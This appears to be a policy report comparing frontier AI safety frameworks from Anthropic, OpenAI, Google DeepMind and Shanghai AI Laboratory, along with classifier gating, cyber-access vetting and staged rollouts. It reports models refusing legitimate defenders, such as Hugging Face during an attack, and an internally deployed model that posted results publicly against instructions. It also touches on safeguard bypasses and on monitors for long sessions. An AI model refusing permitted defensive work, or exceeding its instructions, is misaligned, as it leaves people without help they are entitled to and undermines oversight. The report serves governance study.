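The threshold in the last row can be met by either of two tests. The first is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, and the second if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation. The July revision narrowed the second test. If AI greatly speeds up research but something else, such as a chip shortage, holds the overall pace steady, the threshold is not met. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and it admits that the threshold has been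 hard to define.

Outsiders have already disputed how Anthropic applies its framework. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the testing group METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told American investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on the models it expected to build. The safety report for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the filing, concluded with some uncertainty that the model was below the threshold.

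This matters because several duties depend on whether a particular model has crossed the automation threshold. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It must commission an outside review if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed this threshold, and the public version omits information a safety researcher would need. A company that has met the threshold with models it is still building may not yet have to commission that review. METR's November assessment shows that Anthropic sometimes arranges outside scrutiny anyway.

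### When Anthropic would delay

Anthropic's framework keeps a weaker form of its old promise to pause, in an appendix about competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The delay ends if Anthropic loses its lead. If rivals have such models, and there is strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. If one rival merely adopts a better safeguard at similar cost, Anthropic will try to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

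Together these rules leave out the case that seems most likely, a close race in which some developers are careful and others are not. The condition about rivals is also easy to fail. If there are four rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of having contained the risk, the chance that all four have is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, and Anthropic would still need strong evidence that they had. If every developer copied the appendix, each could wait for the others to become safe first.

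Anthropic keeps the right to pause in any other circumstances, and says it would strongly consider doing so. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve each Risk Report and the plans that follow from it. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, must also approve. This is a good rule for other developers to copy, because it means more people review the most self-serving argument.

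### High and Critical at OpenAI

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three risk areas. It addresses severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches High if it could make existing routes to such harm easier, and Critical if it could open new ones.

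| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making known threats | Lets an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without human help |
| Hacking | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
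| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher of 2024 a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a model rated High. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it, because it could do harm from inside the company or if stolen. In the self-improvement category, the High rating that GPT-6.2 Astra received in November 2026 carries a light requirement of stronger security, with no limits on what customers may do.

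OpenAI's and Anthropic's top thresholds for automated research are far apart. Anthropic's is a doubling of the pace of progress, and OpenAI's Critical threshold is roughly a fivefold increase. On Anthropic's illustrative figures, a doubled pace means that effective scale grows 81-fold in a year, while a fivefold pace means growth of about 59,000-fold. The comparison is loose because the two companies measure progress differently, but Anthropic could declare its threshold crossed long before OpenAI had to halt anything.

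In its 2025 framework, OpenAI did not specify what safeguards a Critical model would need, but said it would halt further development until it had. In August 2026, as Astra approached the Critical level in hacking, OpenAI promised to revise the framework. Anthropic had likewise left its upper levels blank. Leaving safeguards unspecified puts off the decision about them until a model is finished, which setting limits in advance should prevent.

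In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a broader rule for training. Developers would have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the activity is acceptably safe. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that anyone can yet make such cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. But the rule would apply to every frontier run, without anyone first having to agree that a model was Critical.

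OpenAI's framework, like Anthropic's, takes competitors' actions into account. If a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

### Google DeepMind's levels and China's coloured lines

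Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which dates from May 2024, defines Critical Capability Levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. The levels cover weapons, hacking, automated AI research and harmful manipulation, and the company takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. It runs "early warning" tests meant to flag a model before it reaches a critical level. Once a model reaches one, Google DeepMind withholds general release until an internal body has accepted a safety case. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels.

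The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by the consultancy Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, sets yellow lines, which are early-warning indicators, and red lines, which no model should cross. Below the yellow line, in the green zone, developers deploy a model normally and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, they strengthen safeguards and control who may use it. Beyond the red line, they suspend development, deployment or both. Assessors place a model by considering its abilities, who might misuse it and the setting in which they would use it. The Chinese lines are therefore closer to risk thresholds than most Western capability thresholds are.

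When the laboratory applied the lines to leading models in July 2025, none crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and the testers could not rule out yellow for most models in biology and chemistry. No model reached yellow in hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Those models are now far out of date. A line that most models on the market have already crossed is also little help to a developer deciding which to restrict first.

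| Framework | Signals | Responses on the ladder | Who decides | Outside review | If safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tests, expert judgement and the pace of progress | Levels 1, 2 and 4 as planned measures, level 5 in stated circumstances | Chief executive and safety officer, sometimes the board and Trust | Required for some reports on highly capable models | Delay, but only under certain conditions about competitors |
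| OpenAI | Tests and expert judgement in three areas | Levels 2 and 4 at High, level 5 at Critical | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Outside testers, and embedded assessors since November 2026 | No deployment at High, no further development at Critical, unless a rival's conduct leads OpenAI to relax the rule |
| Google DeepMind | Early-warning tests for critical levels | Mainly levels 2 and 4 | Internal governance bodies | At the company's discretion | No general release until the safety case is accepted |
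| Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory | Ability, possible attacker and setting | Levels 0 and 1 in green, 1 to 4 in yellow, 5 in red | The developer that adopts it | Encouraged | Suspension beyond the red line |

In every row, the company that profits from the model also decides whether to restrict it. The embedded assessors are the most promising change. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work on the company's premises, under protocols that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. They can report what they find, so outsiders don't have to rely only on the company's word. But none of the frameworks lets an outside assessor stop a release.

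### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern the whole process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, with Anthropic's framework at the top. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 52%, so about half of what the criteria require was missing from every framework.

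Almost none of the companies put a number on the risk they would tolerate, stated the capabilities at which they would pause development, or had a systematic way to look for risks nobody had thought of.

The grades measure written policies, so a company's score may not reflect whether it follows its policy or how carefully it behaves. They also depend on the view that AI developers should manage risk the way the aviation and nuclear power industries do, although those industries have data that AI developers lack. The grades predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which would probably gain points for its regular Risk Reports and lose points for its weaker commitment to pause.

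### The argument over version 3.0

Critics of the new policy object that Anthropic gave up its binding limits just as its models were getting close to them. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, anticipated that objection but disputed that the limits were binding. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, so the limits were less firm than many readers had thought.

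Anthropic's main argument is that, because the risk to society depends on every developer, one careful company pausing alone would let the least careful developers set the pace if others carried on without strong safeguards. Anthropic says it would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models and to influence the rest of the industry.

A pause by Anthropic could make the world less safe, but whether it would depends on quantities that the policy does not estimate. Suppose a pause would cut Anthropic's own contribution to the chance of a catastrophe by two percentage points. It would make the world less safe only if it raised everyone else's contribution by more than two points. Rivals might speed up to win Anthropic's customers, or slow down if Anthropic had been the competitor they were trying to catch. As Koessler and colleagues warned, careless developers can also justify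 themselves by arguing that pausing would make the world less safe.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, cautiously sides with Anthropic. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. It welcomes the new reports but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own account. It also raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their promises without adding anything in return.

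Both sides can cite Anthropic's conduct since then. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, though no incident had forced it to. It did so mostly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it pursues the goals its developers intend). Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. The company has therefore slowed down voluntarily, at some disadvantage to itself, in a field where the leading developers are seldom more than a few months apart.

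Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities for 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer inadequate. If six more generations separate the start of runaway self-improvement from superhuman AI, which Häggström considers optimistic, the waits add up to 84 days. The actual delay would be shorter, because the research can continue with the previous model. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and a small first step.

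The strongest argument for a firm commitment is that rivals and governments can plan around it. A competitor that knows Anthropic will stop at a stated point can safely promise to stop there too, but it can't base such a promise on a six-week delay it learns about afterwards. Version 3.0 gives Anthropic more room to act sensibly in circumstances nobody foresaw, but makes a joint slowdown harder to arrange. A regulator can avoid this tradeoff by imposing the same limit on all developers at once.

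### Thresholds shared among developers

In *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI proposed on 30 November 2026 that the industry keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each of a series of agreed thresholds before going further. The thresholds could rise as safety methods improved and as people themselves became more capable. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI, which had halted some training earlier that year, argues that a company holding back alone falls behind, and that common rules would let each developer know what its rivals had to do.

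To tell when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it was not trained on. Better models have lower scores. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word fragment as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Developers can calculate perplexity repeatedly during training with little computation. It also reflects gains in efficiency, which a threshold based on computing power does not capture.

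OpenAI published its own perplexity scores, even though they show competitors where it stands. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary by Mowshowitz on Don't Worry About the Vase, welcomes this but points out that perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, although the later model could do far more, because the progress came from later training. A perplexity threshold set a little beyond GPT-4's score would have missed the whole development of reasoning models.

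Perplexity scores from different developers are also hard to compare, because each company splits text into fragments differently. If two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one company's method produces 20% fewer fragments, the same total uncertainty is spread over fewer fragments and is 25% higher per fragment. Perplexity grows exponentially with uncertainty per fragment, so a score of 5 becomes about 7.5. Measuring uncertainty per character would remove this distortion but not the effect of different training data, so a neutral body would need to hold a secret set of test texts.

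With those fixes, perplexity, like the general capability indices discussed earlier, would be reasonable grounds for ordering tests and watching a model more closely (level 1). It gives too little information about any particular danger to justify more.

The harder part is defining the check. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a news site's AI-assisted summary, notes that OpenAI specified neither the first threshold nor the evidence needed to pass. Both AISI and OpenAI have found that frontier models are getting harder to monitor. If developers had to show that a new model was as easy to monitor as today's, the next generation might well fail, and the rule would slow every developer. A laxer standard might not stop anyone for several generations. Developers negotiating the standard will know roughly whether their next model would pass.

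OpenAI has also left open who would review the evidence and who could order a developer to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes settling these questions by law. He calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but supports legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit AI self-improvement and how fast the frontier advances.

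## Restricting who may use a model and what it will do

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both built models that could break into well-protected software, and both combined the same two measures. They blocked the dangerous abilities for the public (capability gating, level 2) and offered them to vetted defenders (restricted access, level 4). A developer that can identify trustworthy users can block more for everyone else.

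### From hand-picked partners to an application form

At first, Anthropic only restricted who could use its model. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and Anthropic had no safeguards good enough for a public release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage.

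By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations, based in over 15 countries, would join. Anthropic chose organisations where attackers could do the most damage by getting into their software. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A week later it offered the partners Mythos 5, a cheaper successor.

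Anthropic also expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need such tools. If the number is 200,000, the roughly 200 partners were 0.1% of that group. OpenAI had earlier planned to admit more users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI intended to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, provided they passed its checks. Anthropic also moved towards wider access in October, when it expanded its Cyber Verification Program from one level of access to three. Glasswing members are moving to the highest level. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

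| Tier | Who may apply | What it allows | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming that a flaw is real | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks to test defences, and writing the tools for them | 75 | Two weeks, though high demand has slowed reviews |
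| Specialized Access | Organisations that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Authorised use of the most dangerous techniques | 25 | None |

### Vetting, logging and withdrawal

Anthropic asks individual applicants for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations supply a legal name, address and registration number, and describe their security work. For Red Team Access, a security firm also needs evidence in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without any of these can qualify if it has been registered for a year, publicly offers testing services, employs two certified testers and can supply a recent report or client reference. Anthropic also relies partly on applicants' word, since they must attest to their own security, including background checks and company-controlled devices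 for the upper two tiers.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue for ordinary defensive work and Red for authorised attacks and advanced research. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a company fills in a form and is asked to verify its business through Persona, an identity-checking service. OpenAI then decides which tier and models the company may use. Access starts only when an administrator turns it on for particular staff or projects. By default, OpenAI also accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber, its most specialised hacking model, only from approved internet addresses.

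Leaving access off by default limits the damage from a stolen password, because most accounts at an approved company still reach only the ordinary model. Individuals need a physical security key, and OpenAI lets them apply only for Blue.

Developers should collect identity information before they need it. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

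After admitting users, the developer has to monitor what they do. Anthropic requires members of its programme to let it retain their data, with exceptions for some organisations, and its staff by default review requests that automated systems have flagged. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees a violation. If an organisation on its developer platform exceeds the user limit for its tier, all the organisation's workspaces automatically lose their special access until it is back within the limit.

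OpenAI's *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, the Albanian version of its application page for trusted cybersecurity access, includes the terms in English. Customers must report suspected misuse immediately, and OpenAI can suspend them without a refund at its sole discretion. If someone uses a customer's credentials in breach of the terms, the customer must cover third parties' claims against OpenAI, and the usual cap on liability does not apply. That gives a company a strong reason to supervise its staff.

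Vetting customers does not cover everyone who can gain access to a model. Fortune (2026) reported that an unauthorised group had been using Mythos Preview since its release, having gained access partly through one member's work for an Anthropic contractor. Developers should vet their contractors at least as strictly as their customers.

### Four ways to block an ability

The simplest form of capability gating is to train the model to refuse. On a set of hacking jailbreaks, OpenAI raised the refusal rate from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for Astra. But trained refusals are part of the weights, so a developer can't easily remove them for one customer and keep them for another.

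In August OpenAI measured how often its models would complete advanced hacking requests, such as bypassing a login. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its public safeguards. With the outer safeguards removed, as they are for Blue users, it completed only 2.0%, because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is trained to refuse less and is available to Red users, completed 95.0%. Blue users do get more help with routine defence, which this test did not measure.

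Classifiers are separate from the model, so a developer can switch them on or off for each group of users, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At the launch in June, Anthropic put classifiers on Fable for hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, also lists requests about building cutting-edge AI. A developer can approve users for one field without unlocking others. Security partners received Mythos 5 without the hacking classifiers, and Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version with the biology classifiers off and the hacking ones still on.

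Before the launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on Fable without finding a universal jailbreak, although AISI made progress towards one in a short test. The classifiers can have little effect on how well the model does permitted work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that November's public model, Fable 5.2, scored 74.6% on a set of scientific research tasks, while Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 75.3%.

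When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, the system passes it to a weaker model and tells the user. The weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, and Opus 5 later replaced it for biology. For a student asking about cell division, a slightly worse answer is much better than none. But the fallback is safe only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability, so the developer has to test that model too. Opus 5 has its own classifiers, and according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, it passes suspicious hacking requests to Opus 4.8.

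Without tools such as internet access or the ability to run programs, a model might still describe an attack but could not carry one out. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to run security work in isolated environments away from the open internet. It also offers "auto-review", which checks actions that need extra permissions before the model takes them. These measures help against a model that exceeds its instructions, but much less against a skilled attacker, who can copy code the model writes and run it elsewhere.

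### The safety margin

No classifier perfectly separates harmful requests from harmless ones, so the developer has to choose between blocking more harmless requests and allowing more harmful ones. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones. It calls this a safety margin, and it gave Fable a much larger one than any earlier model had. Because of this margin, minor jailbreaks do little harm.

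A classifier that blocks harmful requests can also block many harmless ones. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests but wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. Each day it would stop 99 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones.

| | Requests per day | Blocked | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 99 | 1 |
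| Harmless | 9,999,900 | about 50,000 | about 9,950,000 |

Only about one blocked request in 500 is harmful, so a developer can't treat a single block as proof of bad intent or ban people for it. Having staff read every blocked request would also be difficult, because at two minutes each it would take about 200 people working full time. Looking for patterns across an account's requests makes more sense. Similarly, OpenAI's models refuse a broader range of hacking requests from accounts the company considers higher risk.

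Users notice even a 0.5% error rate. If a session contains ten requests and the errors are independent, 4.9% of harmless sessions (1 − 0.995¹⁰) will have at least one wrongful block. Anthropic reported that Fable's classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, counting both correct and mistaken triggers.

Two classifiers in sequence can reach this accuracy with less computation. For Opus 5, a quick check of the model's internal activity runs on every request and sends suspicious ones to a second model, which examines the text. Suppose the first stage flags 99.5% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and the second confirms 99.5% of the harmful requests it receives and 10% of the harmless ones. Together they block 99% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones, as in the example, but the second model, which takes more computation to run, processes only a twentieth of the traffic.

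The developer could also widen the margin. Suppose this raises the share of harmful requests caught to 99.9% and the share of harmless requests blocked to 2%, stopping 0.9 more harmful requests a day and blocking 150,000 more harmless ones. If each wrongful block costs the user 10 cents' worth of time, stopping each additional harmful request costs about $17,000. For the $50 billion cyberattack in the earlier example, the wider margin is worthwhile if more than about one in 3 million of those additional harmful requests would lead to such an attack. If a block costs the user $1, the threshold rises to about one in 300,000. Passing blocked requests to a weaker but still good model lowers the cost of each wrongful block, which helps justify a wider margin.

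Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic narrowed the block over the next two months. It rewrote the rules that define harmless questions, consulted experts, produced new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Fable could now explain laboratory results and symptoms, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

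It is sensible for a developer to start with a broad block when one missed request could be catastrophic, provided it keeps narrowing the block afterwards. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users would also see about 60% fewer interventions on hacking requests. Anthropic gave a figure for the drop in blocked biology requests, but said only that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Whenever a developer loosens a classifier, a regulator should ask how often it blocks harmless requests and how often it misses harmful ones.

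Tightening a classifier can also disrupt legitimate use. After Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked their technique over 99% of the time but interrupted ordinary programming more often.

### Models that anyone can download

User vetting, classifiers and fallback models depend on the developer's servers. Someone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without these safeguards, and can undo its trained refusals for little money. For an open model, the developer therefore has to do any gating before publishing the weights.

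Developers can try to limit what a model will do by leaving dangerous material out of its training data, but this may achieve little. In a hypothetical example, a developer's last model scored 30% on a hacking test, and its new one would score 90% with ordinary training. Leaving out material about cyberattacks lowers the new model's score to 80%, which removes only a sixth of the improvement.

A result like this is plausible because attacking software takes much the same skill as writing and repairing it. A developer can remove hacking guides from the training data, but it won't remove programming material if it wants to sell the model to programmers. Anthropic kept hacking tasks out of Opus 5's training and still added classifiers to the model. Removing data may work better in biology, where knowing how to make a particular pathogen is less useful for everyday work.

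Other people can also put the missing knowledge back by training the published model on it. Toh and Jain argue that an open release should be judged mainly by whether its safeguards survive deliberate attempts to train them away. Before publishing, a developer should therefore retrain a copy of its model on the dangerous material, with a budget that a serious attacker could afford, and test the result. If a few hundred dollars of retraining brought the score in the example back to 90%, a regulator should treat the model as scoring 90%.

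If the model fails that test, the developer can host it and publish a weaker one. Toh and Jain's middle tier also allows registered users to download models. This discourages casual misuse, but recipients can pass the weights on, so it is a poor choice for a model with dangerous abilities.

### Defenders who are refused

Restrictions that block attackers also block defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face asked Anthropic's models for help with its defence, and they refused. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that Hugging Face turned to an open Chinese model instead. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) found that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates from the leading models. OpenAI acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful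 cyber tools* that limiting Astra would prevent some legitimate defence.

Developers' main response is to admit more defenders. Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is quick for a vetting scheme but far too slow for a company already under attack. Hospitals, utilities and software hosts should apply before they have an incident, and developers should keep an emergency route for those that have not applied.

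Small organisations may not have anyone qualified to use the model even if they are admitted, but security firms can do the work for them. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme in which approved partners, including Accenture, IBM and Cloudflare, use the models on customers' behalf without giving them access. Anthropic has a similar arrangement for managed services, in which the customer never prompts the model or sees its raw output. These arrangements reach many more organisations, though customers have to pay the partner. StateScoop reports that Anthropic has also committed up to $15 million in credits to help US state, local, tribal and territorial governments defend themselves. The credits are useful, but small compared with the $100 million Anthropic set aside for Glasswing, whose launch partners include some of the world's richest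 companies.

### Who decides, and what they can see

Restricted access gives a developer power over other businesses. An approved security firm can find flaws faster than a rejected competitor, which may never learn why it was rejected. OpenAI, which regards sales of defensive tools as an important source of revenue, declined to name the organisations that first received Astra's full hacking abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish what applicants need to show, and Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. Several developers run such programmes, so a firm rejected by one may be accepted by another.

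This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the company that wrote the criteria also applies them and reviews any second attempt. Toh and Jain would have public bodies run the tiers instead. A smaller change would have the developer give written reasons for every rejection or removal and allow an appeal to someone outside the company. That would limit the developer's power while still letting it act quickly. An urgent removal could take effect at once, with the appeal afterwards.

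Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days by default, even when customers reach them through another company's cloud. A security team's records may describe flaws it has not yet repaired, which would make the records valuable to a thief. Anthropic says it logs every time a person looks at the data, does not train models on it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. It is also developing a system that would run automated checks on records stored in the customer's own infrastructure. This would keep sensitive material in fewer places but make it harder for investigators to link the parts of an attack spread across several customers. Until the system is available, some customers with an existing exemption can use Mythos 5.2 without having their data retained, and Anthropic should admit them only after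 stricter vetting.

### When the same ability is available elsewhere

Restrictions on one company's model protect less if attackers can use another. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. The Decoder reports that AISI estimates that open models trail the leading ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. AISI warned that open models' growing hacking abilities create a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

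The case for restricting access anyway is that defenders can use those months to repair software. The benefit depends on how many flaws they fix. Anthropic found that its partners could discover flaws faster than anyone could check, report and repair them, so the count of 10,000 serious flaws they had found by June overstates the protection gained. A better measure would be the share of those flaws that users had patched by the time an open model could find them.

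Developers should also compare the requests they block with what freely available models will do, perhaps every month. Once attackers can download a model with the same ability, blocking it mainly inconveniences defenders, so the developer should narrow the block, one ability at a time. For example, if an open model can find ordinary flaws but cannot break into a hardened browser, the restriction on the second ability would still be worth keeping.

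## Releasing in stages under closer monitoring

A developer that has vetted its first users must decide when to admit others. A staged rollout is meant to limit the effects of a fault the developer missed in testing to a few hundred people rather than millions. This works only if the developer can notice the fault while the group is still small.

### Choosing the first group

The safest group to give a model to first is often not the most informative. Vetted security firms will test the model's hacking abilities thoroughly and report what breaks, but very few will try to misuse it, and they won't use it the way a student or an accountant would.

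Developers can also release a model to their own staff first, since they can watch staff closely and cut off their access at once. This is riskier than it sounds because a model in internal use can reach the internet, staff messages, source code and company infrastructure, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on OpenAI's safety process. OpenAI regards moving a model out of a sealed research environment as a major change in risk.

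OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal release in which a limited number of staff used a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had missed. It once posted results to a public website despite instructions to share them only inside the company. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then replayed some of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor and restored limited access.

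The replay was a fairly easy test, because OpenAI had built the safeguards with those failures in mind. Starting with a small group limits the number of incidents, but the effects of a single incident can still spread beyond that group. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, but the post was about an open contest, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

### How many clean sessions are enough

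Before the first stage, the developer has to define what counts as an incident and decide how many sessions without one would justify widening access. If each session has the same probability p of an incident, and sessions are independent, the chance of no incidents in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

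Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, the incident rate could still be 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 sessions without an incident. At that rate, 10 million sessions would produce 10,000 incidents.

The same rule shows how fast a developer can widen access. If the next stage has g times as many sessions, it could bring up to g × n × 3/n = 3g incidents. A tenfold widening therefore allows for up to 30 incidents, however large the stages are. A plan might look like this:

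| Group | Clean sessions before widening | Upper limit on the incident rate | Incidents this allows in the next group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 30 in 30,000 sessions |
| Vetted organisations | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30 in 300,000 sessions |
| Some paying customers | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 a week, if the public runs 10 million sessions a week |

Thirty incidents may be tolerable if each is a deleted folder, but not if each is a break-in at a hospital. Where even one incident would be too many, the developer would do better to count warning signs, such as attempts that a safeguard blocked, and rely on other evidence that the safeguards work.

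For lesser incidents, requiring zero incidents is usually too strict. Astra drew serious flags at a rate of 0.063% in OpenAI's replay of staff tasks, and at that rate it would have only a 15% chance of getting through 3,000 sessions without one. A plan can allow one or two incidents if it requires a larger sample. One incident raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n and two raise it to about 6.3/n, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take 4,700 sessions with one incident or 6,300 with two.

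The developer has to choose the sample size and the permitted number of incidents beforehand. If it starts with 3,000 sessions, extends to 4,700 after one incident and to 6,300 after another, a model with a true incident rate of 1 in 1,000 sessions has about a 9% chance of passing, rather than the 5% it would have if both numbers were fixed in advance. Each stage also needs a minimum length in days, because a popular model can run 300,000 sessions in an afternoon, while some agents work on one task for weeks.

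The plan should name the events that would stop the rollout from expanding, and who acts on them. For example, an unexplained incident could freeze the rollout at its current group, more folder deletions than the plan permits could return the model to the previous group, and a confirmed break-in to an outside system could withdraw it from everyone. Going back is much easier if the older model stays in service until the last stage ends.

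### Why attackers don't fit the calculation

A first stage without incidents shows very little about rare misuse. If one user in 100,000 wants to do serious harm, a first group of 1,000 people chosen at random has about a 1% chance of including such a person, and a vetted group has an even lower chance.

The rule also assumes that p stays the same. An attacker changes a request until it works, then reuses the method or shares it, so the rate of harmful sessions can stay near zero for months and then jump in a day. Sessions aren't fully independent even among honest users. If 30 companies each run the same task 100 times, the 3,000 sessions may provide little more information than 30 independent ones, for which the upper limit is about 10%.

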